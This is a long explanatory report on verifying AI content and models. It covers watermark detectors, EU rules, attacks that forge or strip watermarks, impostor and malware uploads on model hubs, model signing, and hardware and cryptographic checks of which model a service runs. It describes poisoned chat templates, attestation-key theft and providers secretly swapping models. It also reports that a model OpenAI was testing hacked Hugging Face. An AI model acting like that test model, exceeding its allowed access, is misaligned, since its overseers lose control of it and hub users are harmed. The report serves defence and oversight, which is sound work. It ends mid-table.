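In June 2026, according to IPTC, fact-checkers still had to upload a picture to each AI company's tool separately. That partly changed on 7 October, when Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone after more than a year of limited testing. The detector checks pictures, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

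The detector works across these companies because they all use Google's watermark. A picture editor can now run one check instead of four, but this also makes Google the registrar for its competitors' pictures. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google bars bulk queries. A clean result also doesn't show that a person made the file, because a picture from a generator that has never used SynthID would come back clean too.

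Anthropic's key can't detect another company's text watermark, even if both companies use the same method, because their keys would be different. An editor who wanted to know whether any large AI company's model had written an article would need to get approval from each company separately.

### What the EU requires of a detector

Article 50 of the AI Act requires AI companies to mark their generators' output and make it detectable. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for failing to register a high-risk system.

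The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show national authorities that their own methods are adequate. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

Signatories must generally put two marks on pictures, video and audio: signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and passages of 200 tokens or fewer are exempt. Signatories must also provide a free detector, open to the public if the public may see the content. Because text watermarks are less reliable, a company may restrict its text detector to verified experts until the technology improves, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

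Several of the code's rules reduce how much users must trust the keyholder. On request, the company must give its answer in a digitally signed form that includes a hash of the content and the time. The signature prevents the company from later denying its answer, but doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. National authorities can demand access to the detector and the company's test records. A company that closes must give the authorities confidential access to its detector so that they can still check older content.

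The code sets no maximum error rate, and until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their detectors with their own. The code requires companies to let journalists, fact-checkers and researchers make unlimited queries, but it also encourages them to limit the rate of queries to prevent attacks. A company could do both by limiting the rate of public queries and giving approved users separate access, but the company would then also decide who counts as a journalist.

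By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a common way to query one another's detectors, join a shared detector open to any signatory, add a publicly readable "signpost" that shows which detector to use, or propose something comparable. Google's portal most resembles a shared detector, but to satisfy the code it would have to be open to small companies too.

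Anyone can read the signpost, but the evidence stays in the secret watermark, so a forged signpost would send the checker to a detector that finds nothing. According to the law firm Freshfields, the second draft required a publicly readable watermark in all audio, pictures and video, but the final version made it one of several options.

### Publishing the key

In these schemes, the same key makes and checks the watermark. If a company published its key, anyone could repeat the count of green words without needing the company's permission or trusting its result. But anyone could also choose green words deliberately and pass off a hateful essay as the company's output, or swap green words for red ones until the surplus disappeared.

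Digital signatures solve the forgery problem by using separate keys to sign and check. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide a signature in the text itself. The model first writes an opening passage normally, and a program hashes that passage and signs the hash with a private key. As the model continues, the program resamples each short run of words until it encodes the next bit of the signature. A checker reads the bits from the text and uses the public key to test them against the opening passage. Without the private key, nobody can write new text that passes.

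A compact signature has about 380 bits, so embedding it at three words per bit would take more than 1,100 words, while counting green words can give strong evidence from 200. The signature check also fails if someone changes one word of the signed opening, because that changes its hash. Checkers also need a trustworthy source for the company's public key, so they still have to rely on a certificate authority or something like it.

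If a watermark survives light editing, a forger can take a genuine passage, insert a "not" that reverses its meaning, and present the result as something the company's model wrote. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu et al., 2024) describes this trade-off between surviving edits and resisting forgery. It also shows how attackers can use a detector that anyone may query to guide both removal and forgery. OpenAI and Google therefore have a security reason to limit queries, but doing so also makes it harder for outsiders to audit them.

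Watermarking is also difficult for models with published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Companies usually add a watermark while the model is choosing its words, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without that step. Christ, Gunn and colleagues instead altered the weights so that the model's ordinary output carried the mark. They proved that nobody can remove it under certain assumptions about what an attacker knows. A developer using their method can publish the model but must keep the alterations secret, because someone who learned them could reverse them.

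### How much editing a mark survives

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) define a strong watermark as one that an attacker can't remove without damaging the quality of the content. They argue that no such watermark is possible if the attacker can tell whether a changed version is still good and can make small random changes that often keep it good. Repeating these changes gradually turns the original into an equally good text or picture that is almost unrelated to it. A detector with few false alarms must treat nearly all such alternatives as unmarked, so the mark eventually disappears. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even the watermarking method.

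The argument depends on whether small changes can lead from one good answer to most others. This is plausible for an essay, which people can write in many ways, but less so for a short factual answer, which has little room for a watermark anyway. Zhang and colleagues expect their two assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improve. Watermarks may still work on content from people who don't try to remove them, which is probably most AI content.

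Later attacks suggest that the theory applies in practice. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, learned enough about several text watermarks from ordinary queries to forge or remove them more than 80% of the time, for under $50. For pictures, Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) attacked seven schemes and cut the detection rate of the most resistant one to 43%. The European Commission's expert study, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), counts how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of its reliability. Keeping the key secret is therefore weaker protection than it sounds, because every marked text that the company's customers receive reveals some of the pattern.

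### Missing a fake or accusing an author

A watermark detector can miss a marked text or flag an unmarked one. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses, so the right threshold depends on how the result will be used.

If a platform labelling AI pictures before an election misses one, thousands of people can end up believing in an event that never happened. Falsely labelling a genuine photograph is harmful too, but the platform can remove the label if the photographer produces the original. An AI company that wants to keep its own model's writing out of its training data can tolerate both errors, since losing 1% of good human text does little harm.

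Schools have the least room for false alarms, because an honest student may face punishment and has no easy way to prove who wrote an essay. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* considers even a 1% rate of false positives unlikely to be good enough for education. Suppose a school checks 2,000 short essays, of which a watermarked AI wrote 200. With OpenAI's published detection rates and a 1% false-alarm rate, the results would look like this:

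| What the 200 students did | AI essays found | Honest essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed in the AI's text unchanged | 160 | 18 | 10% |
| Changed a quarter of the words | 34 | 18 | 35% |

As cheating students edit their essays more, innocent students make up a larger share of the accused. Setting the threshold at 1 in 90,000 would nearly eliminate false alarms in a school of this size, but would also miss more of the edited essays. That seems the better choice for a teacher, who has other ways to question a student about an essay. Teachers who use Claude's detector can't make this calculation from public figures. In August, The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic had published no false-positive or false-negative rates.

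Statistics don't cover honest authors whose text carries a real mark. When Anthropic introduced its watermark, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that text could trigger it even if Claude had only proofread or translated a person's work. Anthropic later explained that proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own words to register, but a translation carries the full mark because Claude chose every word. A Polish scientist who writes a paper herself and has Claude translate it into English will therefore fail a check at any threshold. A journal that treated the mark as proof of AI authorship would be wrong about her, and it would have to ask for the Polish draft to find out.

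## What does a signature on model weights prove?

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers controls what the model adds to each answer. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them, change them and pass them on. Nobody can tell from the weights alone who trained the model or whether someone has altered it since.

People usually download weights from a hub, a website where anyone can open an account and upload models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the best-known hub. A hub is a registry of models. It decides who gets the account name "openai", and that name is a downloader's main evidence that a model came from OpenAI.

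### Borrowed names and stolen accounts

In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), explains that the repository copied the description of a real OpenAI model, Privacy Filter, almost word for word, but told users to run an included program. On Windows, the program downloaded software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that downloaded it had a name suggesting that it checked the files' integrity.

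The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these figures, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. The repository's popularity would have misled anyone who took it as a sign that the account was genuine.

Another campaign began in September. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that the security company Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts posing as sources of small test versions of the Chinese model Qwen2. The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Hugging Face's automated scanners missed it. Hugging Face deleted the first accounts after complaints, but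 19 more repositories appeared within days.

Deleting a file from one hub doesn't remove it from others. Düzgün's scan found five repositories with malware or malicious instructions hidden in model files, and Hugging Face disabled them. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) then found one of the files still available on another hub, Ollama. KIberblick identified it by its hash, without downloading the model.

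A malicious upload from a stolen account is harder to spot than one from an impostor because it appears under the real publisher's name. The best-documented cases involve ordinary software. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) recounts that in 2021 an attacker broke into the account of the maintainer of ua-parser-js, a component with more than 7 million downloads a week, and published malicious versions. For AI models, *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a demonstration in which HiddenLayer researchers impersonated a Hugging Face bot that converts models to a safer file format. An attacker could have used this method to replace other users' models.

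Attackers can also target the hub. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*. An intruder with enough access to a hub could swap the files on any account's page without changing the page or the name.

### Hash the files, list the hashes, sign the list

If a publisher signs a model before uploading it, downloaders can detect whether someone has since replaced it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for these signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the format on behalf of Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA.

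Models usually consist of several files. Besides the weights, there may be a configuration file that describes the model's structure and a tokenizer that splits text into tokens. The signing program hashes each file and writes the names and hashes into a list called a manifest. With invented hashes, a manifest might look like this:

```
model.safetensors    5f2c91...
config.json          91ab07...
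tokenizer.json       c07e4d...
```

The program then signs the manifest and saves the result as a small separate file, so the model doesn't change. To check a download, a program hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and verifies its signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with one of IBM's Granite models. Red Hat deleted the model's configuration file after signing, and the check failed.

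Signing the whole list of files prevents an attacker from combining this year's weights with last year's configuration file. If each file were signed separately, both signatures would still be valid.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign the weights but not the chat template, which arranges a user's message before the model reads it. An attacker who changes the template can change the model's behaviour without touching the weights. Signing every file would prevent this, but is rare on open hubs, according to the paper.

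### Three ways to hold the key

The OpenSSF format lets publishers choose how to manage their keys. A company can use a certificate that ties its key to its name, as websites do. It can also manage a key itself, without an outside authority, or use Sigstore, a free signing service that doesn't require signers to keep a key.

Under Sigstore, the publisher's program creates a new key pair in memory, and the publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate that links the new public key to the login. The program signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key. Someone who checks the model years later can see from the log that the certificate was valid when the manifest was signed.

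| Method | Who vouches for the signer | What a forger needs | How a forgery might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company certificate | A certificate authority, or the company itself | The company's private key, or a false certificate | The company notices and revokes the certificate |
| Self-managed key | Whoever gave the checker the public key | The private key, or a chance to swap the public key | The owner notices and warns each user |
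| Sigstore | The login provider and Sigstore | The publisher's login, or control of the provider or of Sigstore's authority | The publisher spots an unfamiliar entry in the log |

How the checker gets the certificate matters as much as the signature. NVIDIA uses a company certificate, and its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the certificate from the address that serves NVIDIA's catalogue. An intruder who controlled that address could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Customers who had saved the original certificate would see the new model fail the check, but new customers might not notice the replacement.

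A self-managed key requires trusting the fewest people. It suits, for example, a hospital whose supplier can hand over the public key in person. A publisher with a million users it doesn't know will find it much harder to distribute the public key safely and to warn everyone if the private key is stolen.

With Sigstore, the publisher doesn't have to guard a key for years, but users have to trust the login provider. Sigstore's *Threat Model* says that an attacker who controls the provider can sign as any of its users, and that a thief with one person's login can sign as that person. *DiVerify* (2024) proposes asking several providers to confirm each signer, so that breaking into one of them would not be enough to forge a signature. IBM avoids relying on Google or GitHub by running its own login service for signing Granite models. Users then have to check that the signature comes from Granite.Preview@ibm.com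 through IBM's login, as IBM's *Signature verification* instructs, because a valid signature from a similar address would not show that IBM signed the model.

Users also have to trust Sigstore itself. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, five people from different companies and universities hold the keys the whole service depends on. Three of the five must agree to change those keys, so no single keyholder can take over the service.

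Like the logs for website certificates, the public log protects only publishers who watch it for suspicious entries, and Sigstore doesn't do this for them. When Google (2025) announced version 1.0 of the signing software, it wrote that the log makes split-view attacks impossible. But according to Sigstore's own analysis, someone who compromised the log could carry out such an attack, and it would go unnoticed if the monitors failed too.

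### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and describes itself as the first major hub to offer signatures. IBM still describes its signing of Granite models as experimental.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's hub, signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle login. Publishers don't need to do anything, but the signature relies on Kaggle to identify the uploader, so anyone who steals a Kaggle account can produce valid signatures. The signature still improves on an account name because it leaves a public record that the account's owner can find, and it stays with the model when someone copies the model to another site.

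Hugging Face lets users sign individual changes to a repository, but *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that it had no policy on signing. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Changelog* announced that automated systems can publish models by proving their identity each time instead of storing a secret. This removes a secret that could be stolen, but the announcement mentions no signature for downloaders to check. Hubs for ordinary software have gone further. According to McCann, npm, which distributes JavaScript components, introduced Sigstore records in 2023, and Python's main hub followed in 2024.

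Nobody seems to have measured how often people check the signatures on models they download. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It found that producers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but that enforcing the check during download is still manual. Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, a widely used system for running models on company servers. By default, KServe downloads whatever files the given address returns and starts the model.

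Delivery time is a poor reason to skip the signature check. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, although hashing it in a separate pass afterwards can add up to 53%. The proposal to build the check into KServe would let companies refuse models that fail it, much as Chrome refuses unlogged certificates. Without such a check, an intruder at a hub could delete the signature, and the model would look like most others there, which are unsigned.

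### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the files are byte-for-byte identical to the ones a particular key or login signed. If the publisher signed the model before uploading it, users don't have to trust the hub, or any site that copied the model from it, to keep the files intact. A dishonest hub could still hand out an old version with a known flaw, because the old signature remains valid.

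A signature doesn't show that the signer deserves trust. The impostor behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have signed the malware, and a program that checked only whether the signature was valid would have accepted it. To catch the impostor, the program would need a rule to accept Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model, only when OpenAI had signed it.

The signature also doesn't show how the company trained the model. Google's announcement says that signing protects users if nobody has compromised the training systems. A model trained on data an attacker has poisoned can carry a valid signature, just as a sound one can. McCann cites an example from ordinary software, the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool xz-utils, which got past signing because the attacker had manipulated the people in charge of the tool.

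### Signing the result of a safety test

The same method could attach a test result to a model. Suppose an independent laboratory tests whether a model helps users make weapons. It hashes the files it tested, then signs a statement listing the hashes, the name of the test, the date and the score. A hospital that later downloads the model can hash its own copy. If the hashes match those in the statement and the laboratory's signature is valid, the hospital knows that the laboratory reported this score for exactly these files.

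The laboratory should list the files that affect the model's behaviour, not just sign a hash of the whole package. Otherwise the link would break whenever the publisher corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions.

Signing extra claims along with a model's weights is mostly still a plan. The OpenSSF format reserves a place for these claims, but Maruseac and colleagues said in June 2025 that support was still to come. Google hopes to extend signing to evaluation results and to model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models.

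Even when such statements are common, the hospital will have to trust the laboratory to have run the test properly and reported it honestly, and the company to have published its bad results. A borderline model that passes an unreliable test one time in five has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and the company could publish only the pass. Requiring laboratories to log each test before they run it would help, if companies could use only laboratories that do so.

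### Why an altered copy loses the link

Many people fine-tune the models they download, which means training them further on new examples. This changes the weights and therefore the hashes, so neither the publisher's signature nor the laboratory's result applies to the new version. That is the right outcome, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

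The link also breaks when someone merely compresses the weights so that the model fits on a home computer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to repeat the compression and be sure of getting the same file. Using two settings that the model pages had left out, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of eight files exactly.

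The person who compressed the model could sign the smaller copy, but a dishonest compressor could just as easily sign a tampered one. Liu and Tsai therefore suggest that compressors sign a list of everything they used, including the original weights and the software settings, so that anyone can repeat the compression and compare hashes. This would expose a dishonest compressor, but not an attacker who designed the original weights to misbehave only after compression, because the compression itself would be done honestly.

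Repeating a fine-tuning run is much harder, since it needs the training data and far more computing. For now, people mostly rely on what the uploader declares about a model's origin. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named the model they were based on. Some of the others are original models, so the figure doesn't show how many uploaders hide a model's origin. Researchers are trying to work out a model's ancestry from its weights or behaviour, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as work in progress. Watermarks in a model's output are also unreliable evidence of its origin, because *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that they can become undetectable after fine-tuning or compression.

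Regulators can use hashes to approve models more easily than to ban them. If a hospital may run only models on an approved list, any altered copy will fail the check. If a regulator instead publishes the hash of a dangerous model, someone can change a single weight and upload a copy that behaves almost identically but has a new hash.

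## How can an outsider check which model a service is running?

Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not its files, so they have no weights to hash. They have only the provider's word for which weights produced an answer.

Providers can save money by running something other than what they advertise. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists common ways to do this, such as sending requests to a smaller model when the servers are busy, storing the weights with fewer digits, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation or reusing a stored answer to a similar question. A reseller that passes requests on to other companies' servers can do the same. Regulators face this problem too if they approve one version of a model after safety tests and the provider then serves another. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes judging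 which model is running from its output alone as unreliable, even when the answers are good.

Better evidence can come from the chips that ran the model, a mathematical proof about the answer, or running the same request again.

### A report signed by the chip

Attestation typically works like this:

1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
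2. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software before running it. Engineers call the result a measurement.
3. The user's program sends the server a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, the measurement and a public key that the server has just generated. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report.
4. The user's program checks the signature, traces the certificate back to the chip maker and compares the measurement with the published hash of the approved software.
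5. If everything matches, the program encrypts the question with the server's new public key, so that only the measured software can read it.

The measurement identifies the model only if it covers the weights, or if the measured software refuses to load weights with the wrong hash. A publisher's signed list of model files can supply the right hash.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system of this kind, which handles iPhone requests too demanding for the phone. Apple puts the measurements of all the code in a public transparency log and releases the software for researchers to inspect. It protects the model files against tampering in the same way as the code. An iPhone sends its request only to servers whose measurements match an entry in the log, much as Chrome rejects website certificates that nobody has logged. To run altered software, Apple would have to log it where researchers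 could find it, or iPhones would not connect.

But Apple also makes the chips, certifies their keys, runs the servers and writes the iPhone software that does the checking. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the guarantees as limited because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. In principle, Apple could certify a key that it kept outside any protected chip, and the log would look normal. Apple partly addresses this by having an outside observer monitor the checks on each server before it goes into use.

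NVIDIA's technology separates the two roles, because NVIDIA makes the chips and other companies run them. Its H100 AI chip has had a confidential computing mode since 2023, and a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk shows Microsoft, Google and Amazon promoting such protection for AI by 2024. Typically, an Intel or AMD processor protects the main program, the NVIDIA chip protects the model's calculations, and the user checks signed reports from both. The operator can't easily fake these reports because it doesn't hold the keys inside the chips.

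Instead of trusting the operator, users now trust the chip makers (Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA) to guard their master keys, write sound built-in software and keep secrets from leaking out of their chips. Song adds that the method ties users to particular hardware and does not extend to Google's or Amazon's own AI chips.

### What an accurate report can miss

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains two incidents in November 2026 involving small providers that sell attestation as their main advantage. A security researcher had planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone using them. The reseller OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only on protected hardware. The breached Phala server had been running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the protection was not in force and customers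 had no evidence of which model was answering them.

At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but attackers got in through flaws in the software it protected. The measurement identified the running code but could not show whether it was safe. In August, one group of the volunteers who had been reading that code noted that a sensitive part of it required no password, but missed the two further flaws that the attackers used. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services.

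Apple is more likely than a smaller provider to have outsiders examine what it publishes, because it has a large audience of researchers and pays them for important findings. A smaller provider can publish everything and still have nobody competent look at it. Cloudflare's certificates similarly sat unnoticed in public logs for more than a year.

### Whoever owns the building can open the server

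In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the processors that sign these reports: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. For all three, the attacker must control the server's operating system and have physical access to the server, to fit a small device that intercepts traffic between the processor and its memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on processors with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 and so affects the latest protections.

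The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost less than $1,000. In some cases the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. Someone with such a key can sign a report saying that approved software is running while running something else. NVIDIA's chips are also vulnerable because their protection depends partly on the processor beside them. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could use the stolen keys to run AI workloads without the promised protections.

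SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Both consider attacks that require physical access to the machine outside what these products are meant to stop. That position is defensible when a company rents servers from a large cloud provider, because the data centre has guards and the provider would lose customers if it were caught opening their machines.

An operator under inspection is the worst case, because the likely attacker owns the building, employs the guards, controls the operating system and can take as long as it likes. It could also buy another server of the same model and open it away from inspectors. Extracting one key might be enough, since the operator could use it to sign false reports for other machines until the chip maker revoked it. Unlike DigiNotar, which wanted to find its intruder, an operator that has stolen its own server's key will not report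 the theft.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that security features inside AI chips could give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but that these features face severe security problems. States may also not trust the chip's supplier. Ansari suggests in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) borrowing a more modest standard from nuclear inspections, under which the equipment should show that someone has opened it, even if it can't stop them.

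Apple already does something similar to its own servers. It photographs their components in high resolution, seals each server, arms a tamper switch and checks the hardware again when it reaches the data centre. A regulator could require the same steps with its own seals. It would then rely on inspectors who visit the building, as well as on the chip makers.

### Proving that an answer came from a model

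A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on who owns the chips. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value like the root of a Merkle tree, which prevents it from changing the weights later without anyone noticing. For each answer it then proves a statement of this form:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the answer, W the committed weights, x the question, r the random seed used to choose between likely words, and F the exact procedure for running the model. The checker needs the commitment and the proof, but not the weights.

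Checking a proof takes much less work than running the model. Most of the work in running a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider states that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and see whether the answer equals C times r. This takes three million multiplications. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, because the provider didn't know r when it stated C.

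This test still needs the matrices, which include the weights. Modern systems use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, to reduce each multiplication to a few sums with random multipliers, and the provider proves those sums against its commitment. A program derives the random numbers by hashing what the provider has already committed to, so the provider can produce the proof alone, without choosing numbers that would hide an error.

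*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compared published proof systems and found that they took 0.02 to 0.9 seconds to prove each token. In November 2026 Anthropic released a faster one, FlashProve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that it proves about 110 tokens a second, or 0.009 seconds per token, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on one NVIDIA H100. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system published in the same month.

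| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Tokens in one request | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Proving time on one GPU | about 9 seconds | 92.5 seconds |
| Checking time on a CPU | about 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Size of the proof | about 19 MB | about 141 MB |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

FlashProve's time is an average over batches of 24 requests, and a whole batch takes nearly four minutes. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token, so the work involved is less than the total suggests.

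Proving an answer with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing it. Proving one answer in a hundred would therefore raise a provider's GPU bill by 70% to 95%, and proving one in a thousand would raise it by 7% to 9.5%. Customers or regulators would have to choose which answers to check after the provider had produced them, since a provider that knew in advance could use a different model for the rest.

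### What the proofs leave out

FlashProve and Sable work with whole numbers and exact rules, while AI chips normally compute with rounded decimals. Both systems therefore prove a whole-number version of the model, which sometimes produces different words. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Quality can still be close, since Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on school-style knowledge and mathematics tests. But providers would have to serve the whole-number version to customers, because an honest provider that served the original might be unable to prove its answers.

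The proofs also cover different amounts of the answer. By default, FlashProve checks one token of each request. Solberg points out that it doesn't check the provider's random choices between words, and that it accepts an answer that was cut short as if it were complete. Sable checks every token, the random choices and the stopping point, but each proof reveals a little about the weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret would leak them after about 20,000 proofs.

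Song tries to avoid the whole-number version by proving that the ordinary computation was right to within its normal rounding error. To save time, the proof covers only randomly chosen pieces of the work. A provider that got half the pieces wrong would escape one random check with probability 1/2, and 105 checks with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song needs so many checks because a provider might secretly try up to 2⁶⁴ times until it got a lucky selection. At the default setting, a provider can skip just under half of the work in a category and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take 691 checks per category and about 6.6 times as much computation for each proof. So far Song has proved answers from a model with 0.6 billion weights, which took 450 seconds on a GPU.

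Partial checks can be very fast. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider hashes all the intermediate numbers from a run and reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for a full proof of the same 7-billion-weight model. The check can miss errors elsewhere in the network, and each proof reveals a few of the model's weights.

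Full proofs remove the need to trust the operator and the chip maker, but the checker still relies on the proof software. Anthropic's team had a computer verify the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, though the programs that carry it out have only been tested. The checker also needs the right commitment, because a provider could commit to a cheap model, call it the flagship and still produce a valid proof for every answer. Somebody, such as the laboratory that ran the safety tests, has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model that was tested.

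Anthropic also suggests using such proofs to check whether companies are keeping to limits on AI development. The announcement of *AViD Workshop 2026*, organised by the research group FAR.AI, likewise predicts demand from developers and governments that want credible evidence of each other's restraint. Proofs can show that an approved model produced certain answers, but not that the company's chips did nothing else, because undeclared work has no proof.

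### Running the request again

A trusted party with a copy of the weights can also rerun a sample of requests and compare the results. To reproduce the original answers, the party needs the random seed and the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions the provider added. With a different seed, an honest server may produce "overcast" where the rerun produces "grey", and the rest of the two answers will diverge.

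Even with the same seed, the results can differ because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits but do billions of additions, and the order can depend on the software and on how many other users' requests the server handled in the same batch. Usually only the last digits change, but when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer changes with it.

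A replay therefore has to fix the software version, the number format, the batch arrangement and the order of additions, or else tolerate small differences. DiFR, an experiment summarised by the research training programme MATS, tolerates them. The provider compresses some of the model's intermediate numbers into short fingerprints, and the checker compares them with fingerprints from its own run. The experiment tested whether this would expose a provider that had cut each weight to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 possible values. With two tokens of output, the test's AUC was above 0.999, meaning that if an inspector picked one honest response and one from the cut-down model at random, the second would score as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. This result covers only the 4-bit case, and a subtler change would probably be harder to detect.

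Inspectors need to replay only a modest sample of requests. If a provider swaps the model on 1% of requests, replaying 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one swapped request. The provider has to hand over its fingerprints before it learns which requests the inspectors have picked. Otherwise, it could run the real model only for those requests.

Most customers can't check which model a service is running if the model is secret, because they have neither the weights nor the hidden instructions. A regulator could demand both, but it would then hold valuable trade secrets and read users' questions. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides secure physically, so that the inspected party doesn't have to send its weights to a machine the inspectors control.

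Several companies that hold the same weights could also check one another. If two of them get different results, they can compare their work at the halfway point, then halfway through the half where they first diverge, and so on. In a computation of a billion steps, about 30 comparisons locate the first step they disagree on, and a referee recomputes only that step. This method, called refereed delegation, needs exactly repeatable computation and at least one honest participant. It suits open models better than secret ones, whose weights only the developer and a few partners may hold.

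### Testing the answers from outside

A customer can test a model statistically without the provider's cooperation. Suppose an open model completes a sentence with "grey" 60% of the time, and a cheaper one does so 50% of the time. If the customer sends the sentence 400 times, the two rates differ by about four standard deviations, which is strong evidence. But if the provider swaps the model on only one request in ten, the rate falls from 60% to 59%, and the customer would need about 40,000 requests for equally strong evidence. A carefully chosen set of sentences would work better than a single one, but rare swaps would still be hard to detect from the text alone.

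The provider might also recognise the tester's account and always give it the genuine model. Apple's servers receive requests through another company's relay, and the requests don't identify the user, so nobody can steer a particular person's questions to a compromised machine. A similar relay would make it much harder for a provider to treat testers differently from other users.

### Trust, cost and readiness

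| Method | What the checker still has to trust | Main cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
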